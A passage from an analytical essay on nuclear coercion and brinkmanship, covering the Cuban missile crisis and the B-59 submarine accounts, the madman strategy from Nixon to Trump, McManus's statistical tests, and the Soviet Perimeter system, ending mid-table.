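Kennedy's threat was also compellent, because the missiles were already in Cuba and Khrushchev would lose by removing them. If the challenger loses 10 units by retreating, its critical risk becomes 20/100, the same as the defender's, and no level of risk would make only one side back down. A concession that reduces the challenger's loss to 5 lowers its critical risk to 15%. Even if the defender also loses 5 units by making the concession, its critical risk is still slightly higher, at 15/95, or almost 16%. Kennedy's promises about Cuba and Turkey may have helped by reducing what Khrushchev would lose by retreating.

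### Two U-2s and a submarine

During the crisis, several things happened that neither leader had ordered. An American U-2 spy plane pilot lost his way and flew into Soviet airspace. Pauly and McDermott, citing the political scientist Scott Sagan, report that the fighters sent to meet him carried nuclear-tipped air-to-air missiles because standard alert procedures required it. The United States had also hurriedly turned early-warning radars to face south, which produced false warnings of missile attack.

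On 27 October, Soviet forces in Cuba shot down another U-2 without permission from Moscow, killing its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. American officials had planned to answer such an attack by bombing the missile site responsible, but Kennedy decided to wait. The danger depended first on the Soviet officers' decision to fire and then on Kennedy's response.

The evidence about the Soviet submarine B-59 is much less certain. The National Security Archive (2022), which collects declassified documents, has published many of the records. Four diesel submarines left the Kola Bay for Cuba on 1 October, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October American ships found B-59 and dropped practice depth charges to signal it to surface. Its batteries were running out, and it surfaced that night.

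The most famous account comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio-intercept team. *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) quotes him as saying that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper while they were still under water and shouted, "We will die, but we will sink them all". In Orlov's account, Savitsky then got his anger under control, consulted two officers, including Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and decided to surface.

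Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, gave a different account in 2012. He said that Savitsky panicked after B-59 surfaced, because he thought the Americans were attacking and war had begun. Savitsky ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down from the conning tower. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw the Americans were only signalling. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

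Arkhipov gave his account at a conference in Moscow in 1997. He described planes passing 20 to 30 metres above the tower, searchlights, more than 300 rounds of cannon fire and destroyers cutting across the submarine's path. Savitsky was blinded and could not understand what was happening. Arkhipov said that a captain in that position could have ordered an emergency dive without thinking, and that once the submarine was under water, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been firing at it or past it. He presented this as something that might have happened, and he did not mention his own part in it.

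All three accounts have weaknesses. Orlov was on board but not on the tower, and Ketov was not on B-59 at all. Arkhipov stood beside Savitsky, but he was angry that the story had become public and saw it as part of a campaign to discredit the Soviet armed forces. He used the word "nuclear" only when referring to a newspaper headline. Two other crew members later supported the claim that Savitsky called for the torpedo, though neither saw what happened on the tower.

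A report the submarine commanders drafted in December 1962 mentions no incident on B-59. The National Security Archive thinks they meant to keep the incident secret, but they would also have left it out if little had happened. The Archive accepts that Savitsky gave the order, although elsewhere it calls Orlov's account of it "controversial".

There is good evidence that American forces frightened a captain who had a nuclear torpedo, and fairly good evidence that he briefly lost his composure. The evidence that he ordered the torpedo's use is weaker, and there is no good evidence that he came within seconds of firing it. The accounts also disagree about his state of mind. Orlov described rage and a willingness to die for the honour of the navy, while Ketov described a man who wrongly believed that he was already at war. Better information could correct that belief but might not calm an enraged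 captain.

Whatever Savitsky did could not have influenced Kennedy or Khrushchev at the time, because the Americans did not know how close he might have come to using the torpedo, and his fellow commanders apparently kept quiet about it. He may have increased the chance of disaster without giving either side a reason to back down. The U-2 shot down over Cuba could give them a reason, because both governments knew about it.

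The danger at sea continued after Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, report that the US Navy forced another submarine to the surface on 31 October, still unaware that it was carrying a nuclear torpedo. Some of the pressure had eased by then. The crew of the USS Speed, one of the ships in the hunt, reported that they had not used the special surfacing signals, which they considered part of a quarantine no longer in force. Khrushchev's compliance reduced the risk, as a coercive threat requires, but did not eliminate it.

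### Who decides after an accident

Pauly and McDermott think Schelling left a gap in his argument, because an accident does not start a nuclear war unless somebody then decides to launch deliberately. Even if one side fired a nuclear weapon by mistake, the war would begin only if the other side fired back. In 1985 the political scientist Robert Powell concluded that a threat left to chance therefore still depends on an irrational act, and that if this act is implausible, nothing is left to chance.

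Pauly and McDermott accept that leaders usually still have a choice, but deny that this makes the outcome predictable. Leaders under pressure get angry, panic, want revenge or misread the situation, and their opponents know it. Pauly and McDermott replace Schelling's slope with a series of ledges. A climber who slips lands on a lower ledge, perhaps injured, and has to decide whether to climb back up or go further down.

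They divide the sources of risk into accidents, failures of self-control and failures to control other people. The lost U-2 is an accident. Savitsky's reported outburst is a failure of self-control, whether it came from anger or from a false alarm. Soviet officers shot down the U-2 over Cuba without asking Moscow, which is a failure to control others. The last group also includes limited war, in which one side may unknowingly cross a line that matters to the other.

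They also use the example of the French general Montcalm, who besieged Fort William Henry, a British fort in North America, in 1757. He warned the garrison that once his cannon opened fire, he might be unable to restrain his Indigenous allies. The British held out for another week, then surrendered on his promise of safe passage. His allies, who had expected plunder, attacked the retreating columns and caused dozens of casualties. The danger was real, but warning of it did not bring a quick surrender, and because he could not control his allies, he could not keep his promise.

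Emotion can also make a target harder to coerce. Pauly and McDermott cite research showing that anger makes people seek risks and expect to win, while fear makes them cautious. If an angry challenger thinks the risk is half what it really is, it will hold out until the true risk reaches 20% instead of 10%. A calm defender is also ready to give way at 20%, so the defender loses its advantage even though the stakes are the same.

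Another bias weakens threats that rely on accidents. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that leaders tend to see their opponents as more united and better controlled than they are. A government that believes this may mistake an unauthorised shot for a deliberate attack. It then has less reason to fear that events are slipping out of control and more reason to retaliate.

### Has a war ever started by accident?

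The historian Marc Trachtenberg challenged the idea of inadvertent war in an article from the winter of 1990–91. He argued that strategists had based the idea largely on the crisis of July 1914, when mobilisation plans supposedly took the decision to go to war away from statesmen. He found little evidence that this had happened. In his view the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, gave up trying to keep the peace after weeks of strain and let events take their course. He called this "an abdication of control" rather than a loss of it. Jacques Hymans, who introduces the roundtable, supports the argument but notes that other scholars dispute this reading of 1914.

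Joshua Rovner, another contributor, doubts that threats left to chance have much effect. Almost eight decades of rivalry between nuclear powers have produced no nuclear war, and leaders who were aggressive with conventional weapons became cautious when they considered nuclear ones. He adds that a government that relies on the possibility of accidents may look unwilling to act, so such threats might not coerce anyone or cause a war. Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser, who also study nuclear threats, describe a "brinkmanship myth" because leaders in a crisis try to keep control.

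In their reply, Pauly and McDermott agree in principle that emotion can limit coercion as well as assist it, and say that the net effect is still unclear. Their original article had argued that leaders who try to keep control can still be unpredictable, so the sceptics do not settle the matter by pointing to a lack of clear cases in which leaders lost control of events. Hymans and colleagues also show how much the two sides share. Trachtenberg, like Pauly and McDermott, thinks that wars come from decisions, and a chancellor who gives up under strain is a good example of the human weakness that Pauly and McDermott describe. Trachtenberg's objection therefore weakens Schelling's version of the theory more than theirs.

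Suppose there have been ten crises as dangerous as the one over Cuba. If each carried a 5% risk of nuclear war, the chance of getting through all ten would be about 60%. If each carried a 15% risk, it would be about 20%. The absence of nuclear war is therefore some evidence against crises as dangerous as the middle row of the table, but hardly any against smaller risks. But leaders respond to the risk they perceive, and they may overestimate it, as first players in the experiments by Dufwenberg and colleagues overestimated how vengeful their partners were.

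### Taking the people out

If people are the main source of the chance of disaster, a delegate that never loses control removes much of it. Suppose a crisis carries a 15% risk of disaster, of which 9 percentage points come from the defender's own leaders and officers and 6 from everything else. The challenger accepts a risk of up to 10%, so it gives way. The defender then replaces its people with a calm and reliable AI delegate, and the challenger knows it. The risk falls to 6%, which both sides can tolerate, so the challenger has no reason to back down.

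Some danger remains because a calm delegate can still act on a false alarm or suffer a mechanical failure, and the opponent's officers may be as frightened as Savitsky. But after an accident the delegate would consider its options calmly, and if it considered only the immediate harm, it would choose not to escalate.

Governments face a milder form of this trade-off with human commanders. Pauly and McDermott recommend requiring two people to approve every step of a launch, longer procedures for checking orders, and hotlines between rivals. If Ketov was right, Arkhipov acted as the second person on B-59. Each measure makes war less likely in a crisis but also removes some of the risk that brinkmanship depends on.

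Janice Gross Stein argues in the roundtable that leaders may not know what they would do in a situation until it arises. Neither their advisers nor their enemies can then know for sure. A software delegate may lack this uncertainty, because its owner can run it on an imagined crisis beforehand, and so can an enemy who obtains a copy.

The defender could also create the risk with a lottery like the one in the first section. Schelling devoted a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* to threats and promises with a random element. After a challenge, a delegate could draw a random number and retaliate with a probability of 15%, without feeling anything. Automatic retaliation, which the Soviet Union came close to building, raises that probability to nearly 100%. The challenger would have to know about the draw beforehand, unlike Kennedy, who did not know about B-59's torpedo. Complying would remove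 the risk, whereas the danger at sea continued after 28 October.

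## Leaders who tried to seem mad, from Nixon to Trump

A leader cannot easily leave a nuclear decision to a random draw, but he can try to seem irrational or reckless so that opponents will believe his extreme threats. This is called the madman strategy. Machiavelli wrote in 1517 that it can be wise to pretend to be mad. The idea became more tempting in the nuclear age, when carrying out a threat could destroy the country that made it.

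### Ellsberg's blackmailer

Daniel Ellsberg, a strategist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, lectured on "The Political Uses of Madness" at the Boston Public Library on 26 March 1959. It was one of six lectures he gave on threats. When Harvard's student newspaper reported that he had been assessing the Berlin crisis of the time, Ellsberg wrote to the editors that the whole series was an abstract analysis of threats in bargaining.

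In Ellsberg's scenario, as the political scientist Roseanne McManus explains in *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019), a blackmailer demands something from another state and threatens war if it refuses. The war would be so costly that nobody expects a normal person to start it, so the blackmailer does better if he is "convincingly mad". Ellsberg thought he could be convincingly mad in two ways. He can be unpredictable, so that the opponent thinks him "at least 1% likely to do anything". Or he can be consistent but want strange things. He may not mind the costs of war, for example, or may refuse to accept anything short of total victory.

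Even a 1% chance that a leader is mad can be enough to deter a challenger if the punishment is large. In the first section's example, the challenger's threshold was 10%, but it would fall to 10/1000, or 1%, if the challenger stood to lose 990 units from retaliation instead of 90. A bigger punishment didn't help the calm defender, but it does help a defender whose opponent sees even a small fixed chance of madness, and a nuclear power can threaten a very large punishment.

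Ellsberg wrote in his memoirs that he had never imagined the approach would appeal to an American leader, or thought it remotely advisable. He told McManus that he had meant to warn Americans how their adversaries might behave. He also doubted that Richard Nixon got the idea from him.

### Nixon's secret alert

Nixon described his version to his adviser H. R. Haldeman during the 1968 presidential campaign. He wanted the North Vietnamese to believe that he "might do anything to stop the war". His staff would spread the word that he was obsessed with communism, that they couldn't restrain him when he was angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. He expected the North Vietnamese leader, Ho Chi Minh, to be in Paris within two days, begging for peace.

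The story comes from Haldeman's memoirs, published in 1978. The Bulwark's *‘Madman Theory’ Confronts a Real Madman*, a review of James Boys's history of the subject, notes that no policy paper sets out the theory and that Nixon repudiated it. But Nixon did have a model in John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state he had watched as Dwight Eisenhower's vice-president. Many in Washington credited Dulles with ending the Korean War by hinting that Eisenhower might use nuclear weapons. Nixon called this the "Dulles Ploy". The reviewer thinks Stalin's death probably did more to end the war. In any case, Eisenhower did not need to seem mad, because the United States had used atomic bombs less than ten years earlier.

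The evidence for what Nixon did in office is firmer. Sagan and Suri used declassified documents in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* to show that he ordered American forces onto nuclear alert in October 1969. He meant to signal to Moscow and Hanoi that he would do whatever it took to end the war in Vietnam, and he hoped an alarmed Soviet Union would press North Vietnam to negotiate. In the best-known part of the alert, Operation Giant Lance, B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew patrols near Soviet airspace for three days, as Ju Hyung Kim recounts in an essay for E-International Relations.

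Nixon also wanted to keep the alert secret from the American public and from allied governments, because he knew they would disapprove. Seitz and Talmadge (2020) explain in *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability* that planners therefore chose units that could escape public notice, whether or not they had any connection with an attack on Vietnam. Soviet policymakers said in later interviews that they had noticed American forces changing their status in various places but had no idea why. The Soviet Union did not change its position on Vietnam, and Nixon gained no leverage over Hanoi. The war continued until the Paris accords of 1973, which Kim attributes mainly to attrition and diplomacy.

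The military also altered the signal as orders passed down the chain of command. According to *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, officials and commanders fought some of the president's orders, ignored others and carried out many only in part. They followed some with extra vigour because it suited their own organisations. A Soviet analyst trying to infer Nixon's state of mind from bomber movements was therefore partly seeing the habits of the US Air Force.

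The alert was still dangerous. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, had to relax some of its peacetime safety rules, and Seitz and Talmadge report several lapses, including a near-accident with a nuclear-armed B-52. Like the submarine B-59's torpedo in 1962, the alert raised the risk of disaster without giving the other side a way to reduce it, because Soviet leaders did not know what Nixon wanted.

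A threat of this kind works only if the other side notices it, understands it and believes it. Suppose Moscow had a 90% chance of noticing the alert, a 20% chance of connecting it with Vietnam if it noticed, and a 30% chance of taking the threat seriously if it made that connection. The chance of all three would be about 5%, too low to sway even a challenger with the 10% threshold in the earlier example.

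A clearer signal might not have helped, because Moscow knew Nixon was a shrewd and experienced politician. Seitz and Talmadge quote a Soviet official who said that Nixon "used to exaggerate his intentions regularly", through alerts and leaks. Nixon had once judged the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev the same way. In 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to negotiate a treaty with East Germany or lose their access to Berlin, and he backed the ultimatum with drunken talk of nuclear war. The British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, compared him to Hitler and thought him capable of anything. But Nixon met him in Moscow, saw him pound the table and turn red, and concluded that it was an act. Khrushchev also moved medium-range missiles to bases near Berlin to frighten Washington, but American intelligence largely missed them. He eventually settled for a summit with Eisenhower.

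### Advice against seeming too rational

In 1995 the Strategic Advisory Group gave similar advice to the head of US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces. Its paper *Essentials of Post-Cold War Deterrence* discussed how to deter countries other than the former Soviet Union from using nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and warned that "it hurts to portray ourselves as too fully rational and cool-headed". The group saw some benefit in letting parts of the government appear "out of control", and wanted every adversary to think that the United States might become "irrational and vindictive" if someone attacked its vital interests.

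It is not clear how much official weight the study had. Paul Robinson of Sandia National Laboratories, who chaired the group's policy subcommittee, presented it in April 1995, according to Kristensen's *SAG Study* (2004). After it became public, a spokesman for the command said that a contractor had prepared it (Government Executive, 1998), while CBS News described it as the command's own work. In either case it was advice, and there is no evidence here that a president acted on it.

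The advisers were more careful in the rest of the paper. They wanted the United States to be specific about which acts it was trying to deter and vague about how it would respond. They also wrote that an adversary must always see a "door to salvation" if he reverses course, and that he should not be paralysed by fear. These recommendations tie the punishment to the target's behaviour. But the advisers also complained that American promises not to use nuclear weapons against countries without them limited deterrence. The United States repeated that promise at a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the same month that Robinson presented the study.

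Their historical examples do not involve madness either. They argue that Hitler refrained from using chemical weapons because Roosevelt and Churchill had warned that the Allies would reply in kind, and that Saddam Hussein may have done the same in 1991 because President George H. W. Bush had warned that Iraq would "pay a terrible price". A calm leader could plausibly have carried out either threat. Bush left his response open without seeming mad. When reporters asked whether he meant nuclear weapons, he said it was better never to say what he might be considering.

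In October 1998, the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević asked the American envoy Richard Holbrooke whether the Americans were crazy enough to bomb his country over Kosovo, and Holbrooke told him they were. According to The Bulwark, American aircraft were striking Belgrade within a few months. The threat was genuine, but it did not prevent the war.

### How a pretence wears out

An opponent has to judge from a leader's actions whether he is mad. Suppose that 10% of leaders are mad and carry out every threat, while sane leaders carry out half of theirs. Out of 100 leaders whose threats are defied, the 10 mad ones and 45 of the 90 sane ones will act. A leader who has just carried out a threat therefore has a 10/55, or 18%, chance of being mad. If he backs down instead, the chance falls to zero, because in this example a mad leader never backs down.

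| What the opponent has seen | Belief that the leader is mad | Chance that he carries out his next ordinary threat | Share of sane leaders who get this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 55% | 100% |
| One defied threat carried out | 18% | 59% | 50% |
| Two carried out | 31% | 65% | 25% |
| Three carried out | 47% | 74% | 12.5% |
| One retreat | 0% | 50% | – |

A reputation for madness adds little to ordinary threats, since sane leaders carry out half of those anyway. One retreat lowers the credibility of the next ordinary threat only from 55% to 50%. The reputation matters much more for a threat that no sane leader would carry out, such as starting a nuclear war over a minor dispute, because the belief that the leader is mad is the only reason to take it seriously. A challenger who gives way when a threat has at least a 10% chance of being carried out would give way to such a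 threat from a leader who has just kept his word, because he would put the chance at 18%. He would ignore the same threat from a leader who has just backed down.

This is why pretending can work. A sane leader who carries out a modest threat gains the same reputation as a mad one, and he can then use it to support a much larger threat that he would never carry out. McManus describes a bargaining model by Acharya and Grillo in which pretending to be crazy sometimes gives a rational leader a better result. The pretence depends on the opponent judging the leader's large threats by how he handled small ones. An opponent may reasonably think that a leader who imposes every tariff he threatens would still not start a nuclear war.

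A reputation for madness is hard to maintain. An opponent who gives in learns nothing new about the leader, so a pretender builds his reputation only when someone defies him and he carries out a threat he would rather not carry out. Only one sane leader in eight keeps up the act through three such tests. The act also becomes less convincing if other sane leaders learn it. If sane leaders carry out 90% of their threats, seeing a leader carry out one raises the belief that he is mad from 10% to only 11%.

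A retreat is less damaging if real madmen also back down sometimes. If they do so one time in ten, a single retreat reduces the belief that a leader is mad from 10% to about 2%. He would then have to carry out three threats in a row to bring it back to 10%.

The same reasoning applies to anger. Seanon Wong, whose work on the Berlin crisis McManus cites, found that anger can influence a negotiation when it comes from a leader who is usually stoic. The other side learns much less from the anger of someone who shouts every week. Seitz and Talmadge add that leaders acquire their reputations early in office, so a familiar politician like Nixon could not suddenly convince his opponents that he was a madman.

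### The records of leaders with a reputation for madness

The cases above are a handful that historians found interesting. McManus (2019), in *Crazy Like a Fox*, carried out the first statistical test of the theory on a large number of leaders. She measured reputations by searching news reports for words associated with madness and adjusting the counts for how much coverage a leader would normally receive (*Online Appendix to "Crazy like a Fox"*). After discovering a mistake in a variable for military strength, McManus (2020) published corrected results, which are used here.

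She first examined whether one leader in a pair started a militarised dispute with the other, meaning a threat, display or use of force. This sample has 62,384 observations, each covering one pair of leaders in a given year. She then examined whether the target responded with military action of its own in 759 such disputes. The table converts her estimates into percentages for a typical case, starting from each sample's average.

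| Outcome | No reputation for madness | Slight reputation | Strong reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another leader starts a dispute with this one during the year | 0.7% | 1.1% | 6.0% |
| This leader starts a dispute and the target fights back | 42% | 35% | 59% |
| Another leader starts a dispute and this one fights back | 42% | 34% | 22% |

Leaders with a strong reputation for madness faced far more challenges than others, although the theory predicts fewer. Their targets were more likely to resist when these leaders started a dispute, and the leaders were less likely to fight back when someone else started one, perhaps because some of them were less mad than they seemed or because they faced much stronger countries. In the second and third rows, the results for leaders with a slight reputation for madness are too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

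The first result is fairly robust. It holds when McManus ignores quoted words, uses only sources from outside the United States, or leaves out the English-speaking Western countries, although Saddam Hussein appears in 12 of the 20 observations that most influence it. The finding that targets resist mad leaders is weaker. It almost disappears when she averages reputations over five or ten years, and it rests on only about 14 disputes that strongly "mad" leaders started.

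Causation is harder to establish. Leaders usually get called mad because of things they do, and those actions, rather than the reputation, may provoke other states. McManus controls for how many disputes each leader has recently started, but no set of controls can capture everything that makes a government alarming.

Her results do show a benefit for one group, leaders of weaker countries whom the press describes as only slightly mad. For a leader whose country has a fifth of the two sides' combined military capabilities, a slight reputation for madness cuts the chance that the target fights back from 42% to about 15%. For one whose country has four-fifths, a strong reputation raises the chance to about 68%. McManus thinks this is because a powerful leader who seems mad cannot convincingly promise to leave the target alone afterwards. American presidents usually lead the more powerful country.

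Survey experiments avoid part of the problem of causation because researchers randomly choose which participants read about a leader who seems mad. Schwartz (2023) ran five such experiments in *Madman or Mad Genius* and found that perceived madness brings limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries. This supports the theory more clearly than most earlier research had. But he also found significant drawbacks at home, which could cancel out the advantages.

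Schwartz and McManus may both be right. In a survey that changes only the description of a leader, madness may make his threats a little more believable. Real leaders acquire a reputation for madness by behaving in ways that frighten their neighbours, who respond to that behaviour as well as to the reputation. Survey respondents also do not have to decide whether to go to war.

The domestic costs matter abroad too, because an opponent may expect voters or officials to stop the leader. If it thinks there is an 18% chance that he is mad, but an even chance that his own government would block him, the threat is only 9% credible. Kim argues that Nixon's opponents understood how far American public opinion limited him. The line that his staff "can't restrain him" was meant to remove this doubt, but it was hard for Nixon to make that convincing when he also hid his alert from the public because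 he feared they would disapprove.

### Mad about one thing or about everything

McManus distinguishes leaders who seem mad about one issue from those who seem mad about everything. She also distinguishes leaders who calculate sensibly but want extreme things from those who do not weigh consequences. Her four case studies fit these combinations.

| How others saw the leader | Mad about one issue | Mad about everything |
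|---|---|---|
| Calculates, but has extreme aims | Adolf Hitler in the 1938 Sudetenland crisis | Saddam Hussein |
| Does not weigh consequences | Khrushchev in the Berlin crisis | Muammar al-Qaddafi |

She expects the first kind, extreme aims on one issue, to be the most useful in bargaining. In 1938 many foreign leaders believed that Hitler would fight to unite Germans in one country but would then be satisfied. Britain and France let him take the Sudetenland, the German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. His occupation of the Czech lands the following March showed that his aims went further, so he could not use that belief again.

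General madness makes a leader's threats more believable but removes the reason to give in, because if even those who comply are punished, every target will accept a higher risk of war before complying. It also increases the loss from each concession, because the target can expect more demands. Suppose a state would lose 10 units by meeting a demand and 100 in a war. Its critical risk, the chance of war above which it does better to give in, is 10%. If it expects four more demands of the same size, giving in now means losing 50 units in total, and its critical risk rises to 50%.

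Seitz and Talmadge make the same point about a leader who makes extreme demands on every subject. He is highly predictable in one respect, because his opponents expect more threats whatever they concede, so they may hold out or attack him first. The United States bombed Libya in 1986, hitting a compound that included Qaddafi's home, and invaded Saddam's Iraq in 2003. McManus cites Qaddafi and Saddam as leaders whom American governments thought generally mad, but she accepts that American military superiority also helps explain both decisions.

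Nixon's script combined the types. An obsession with communism is an extreme aim on one issue, and anger that nobody can restrain suggests someone who has stopped weighing consequences. His plan to have his staff spread the story might also have helped with assurance, because a calm adviser could promise that the president would settle down once he had peace in Vietnam. But the North Vietnamese would have had to believe both the adviser's alarm and his promise.

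### Trump's threats against Iran

Donald Trump has praised unpredictability. As a candidate in 2016 he complained that the United States told its enemies everything it planned to do. In 2017 he threatened North Korea with "fire and fury like the world has never seen" and told the United Nations that he might totally destroy the country. In 2019 he recalled that critics had called this approach crazy, and claimed it had brought North Korea to the negotiating table when nobody else could. Seitz and Talmadge reply that he achieved no more than earlier presidents and that North Korea's nuclear forces grew considerably while he was in office. Both claims could be true, since a government gives up much less by agreeing to meet than by disarming.

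In 2026, during the war with Iran, American force failed to make the Iranian government submit. The Bulwark reports that Trump then threatened to destroy the foundations of the Iranian state and eradicate Iranian civilisation. He did not carry out the threat but agreed to a ceasefire that, by the same account, seemed to apply only to the United States. It left the status of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil, in doubt.

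That doubt lasted for months. On 28 August, Zeitzoff (2026), in *It's a Mad World*, still could not say whether the strait was open, and described the United States as in a shooting war with Iran. Any concessions Iran made in return for the ceasefire did not include a clear settlement over the strait.

A supporter of the strategy could say that the threat produced the ceasefire and that Iran might have fought harder without the threat. The fighting had already shown that Trump would use force, so his ordinary threats were believable. But if Iranian leaders thought he stopped because he was unwilling to carry out his most extreme threat, they will find his next one less believable. An outsider cannot tell from the ceasefire alone whether they believed that threat or thought he had backed down.

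It is also unclear why such a large threat settled so little. If Iran's leaders had felt safe in complying, even a 1% chance of destruction should have been enough to persuade them. Perhaps they put the chance lower than that. They may also have expected more attacks or demands if they gave way, or thought that accepting American terms would end their rule, leaving them little to lose by refusing. A more convincing display of madness would help only with their doubts that the threat would be carried out.

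The journalist Bobby Ghosh offered another explanation in *Who the Madman Theory Is Really For* (25 April 2026). He argued that the administration was promoting the madman theory to Americans, to make Trump's conduct of the war look like a strategy in the tradition of Nixon, and had little hope of persuading Tehran. If so, this may have weakened the threat, because an official who tells reporters that the president is only pretending gives the enemy a good reason to think him sane. Nixon had planned to have his staff present his rage as real.

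The reviewer in The Bulwark, by contrast, thinks Trump's volatility is genuine. That would make his threats more believable than Nixon's, but it would also give Iran less reason to trust any agreement with him.

### Unpredictability among allies

Kim makes a conditional case for using the strategy in Northeast Asia. If China cannot tell how the United States would respond to an attack on Taiwan, it might hesitate to try a quick invasion. North Korea, which is used to raising tensions in small steps and then negotiating, might worry about a disproportionate response. Kim sets five conditions. American institutions and forces must behave consistently whatever the president says, and the United States must be able to fight in two places at once. It must also reassure Japan and South Korea, keep crisis hotlines with China, and have an economy that can absorb the shock. Under these conditions,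 the United States would be predictable in almost everything except how far it would escalate if someone attacked.

Trump has used similar methods in trade. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the tariffs a negotiating strategy. Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs* accepts that such a strategy could have some logic but predicts it will probably fail.

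A dispute with Canada tested Trump's approach in August 2026. According to Zeitzoff, Trump had repeatedly belittled the country, called for annexing it, and made demands on matters ranging from the American trucking industry to the status of the French language. Canada walked out of the talks. On 22 August its prime minister, Mark Carney, announced tariffs in retaliation for American tariffs of 50%, and told reporters that "You're at war when you get attacked". Retaliating will probably do considerable harm to Canada's economy.

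Trump had carried out his threat, so Canada had no reason to doubt that he was willing to impose tariffs. Its government may have concluded that giving in would only bring more demands, as in the example of the five successive demands. But it may also have reacted to the insult, like a responder who refuses $2 out of $10, or have expected Canadian voters to punish it for giving in. Zeitzoff stresses that leaders care about status and grievance as well as money and power.

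Allies can also restrain a leader who wants to seem reckless. In late 1950, after China entered the Korean War, President Harry Truman said publicly that he had not ruled out nuclear weapons. Seitz and Talmadge report that the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, came to Washington uninvited four days later and eventually obtained a promise that Truman would consult Britain before any nuclear strike. Consulting allies before making a threat gives them a chance to block it, but surprising them encourages them to do so publicly. Nixon tried to avoid both problems by keeping his alert secret, but the secrecy made the alert harder for Moscow to understand.

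Countries that depend on American protection have a further reason to worry, because an unpredictable president might not defend them. Suppose a rival sees an 80% chance that the United States would defend an ally. If the president starts to seem erratic, the rival may lower its estimate to 50%. Unpredictability makes a threat that nobody believed more credible, but it also weakens a promise that almost everybody believed. Kim expects domestic disputes over nuclear weapons in Japan and South Korea to intensify if the two countries begin to see American unpredictability as unreliability.

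## The Soviet Perimeter system

A leader who seems mad can frighten an enemy only while he is alive to give orders. In the 1970s Soviet commanders feared decapitation, a surprise American attack that would kill the leadership in Moscow before anyone could order a reply. They developed Perimeter, better known as Dead Hand, to launch the surviving missiles even if that happened. As far as outsiders know, no other government has come so close to automatic retaliation.

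According to missilery.info, a website on the history of missiles, a government decree of 30 August 1974 assigned the Yuzhnoye design bureau to develop the main component, a rocket that carries a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. The system entered service in January 1985.

### From the war room to the silos

Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, gave one of the first detailed public accounts of Perimeter in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993). He had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, and American officials had confirmed some of what they told him. Thompson (2009) later interviewed Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Strategic Rocket Forces who had worked on it. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a reference book on the Russian arsenal edited by the physicist Pavel Podvig, also describes the system. Together,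 these accounts suggest the following sequence.

1. In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest military body, sends a coded message to a radio bunker. The message contains part of the codes that normally stop junior commanders from launching missiles on their own. The country's supreme commander must also have approved this kind of retaliation in advance. Until someone switches it on, the system does nothing.
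2. Instruments monitor the country for nuclear explosions by measuring ground tremors, light, radiation and air pressure.
3. If they register explosions, the equipment tests the communication links to the General Staff. If the links still work and there are no further signs of attack for a while, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down, because somebody who can order a response is presumably still alive.
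4. If the links are dead, the authority to launch passes to the officers on duty in the bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. If the officers go ahead, the command rockets take off and broadcast the launch order and codes for 20 to 50 minutes as they fly over the missile fields. Missiles in silos can then launch without any action by their crews.

The Soviet Union rehearsed the last step on 13 November 1984. A radio station near Moscow sent the order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed it to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew from its silo to a test area in Kamchatka, in the far east of the country. American intelligence tracked both launches, which were 40 minutes apart and, according to Blair, seemed unremarkable.

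The system uses both checks because explosions alone might mean a limited attack, which the leaders could answer themselves, and silence alone might mean a power cut. But the instruments cannot identify who caused an explosion. An accident or a terrorist bomb that destroyed the General Staff's headquarters during a crisis could pass both checks, and only the officers in the bunker could then prevent a nuclear war.

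### How automatic was it?

The strongest evidence for a version without those officers comes from Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, includes a record of his December 1992 interview. Korobushin described a system that would launch all remaining missiles if sensors detected light, radioactivity and high air pressure, with "no need for anyone to push a button". When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake might trigger it, he replied that it was not switched on and would be activated only during a crisis.

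Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told the same interviewer that he and his staff had designed the sensor trigger and that his superiors had approved it. According to Surikov, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, who had told the interviewer about the trigger. The published records of both interviews are summaries based on notes. Korobushin's shifts between what "we have" and what "would have been", so he may have been describing a design rather than a working system.

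Other testimony also conflicts. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that General Andrian Danilevich said the Soviets had explored automatic systems but stopped because they were "too dangerous and unreliable". Several other interviewees said the automatic trigger had been deployed for use in a crisis.

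According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the original plan was for the command rockets to launch unless someone ordered a stop within a set time. The planners worried that nobody would be able to stop the countdown, and "by all indications" the Soviet Union never deployed this version. According to the chapter's notes, there is almost no public information about Russian nuclear command, and the description relies heavily on work by Blair and Yarynich. The agreement among the main accounts is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

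| Claim | Evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Command rockets can relay launch orders | The 1984 test and several independent witnesses | Well documented |
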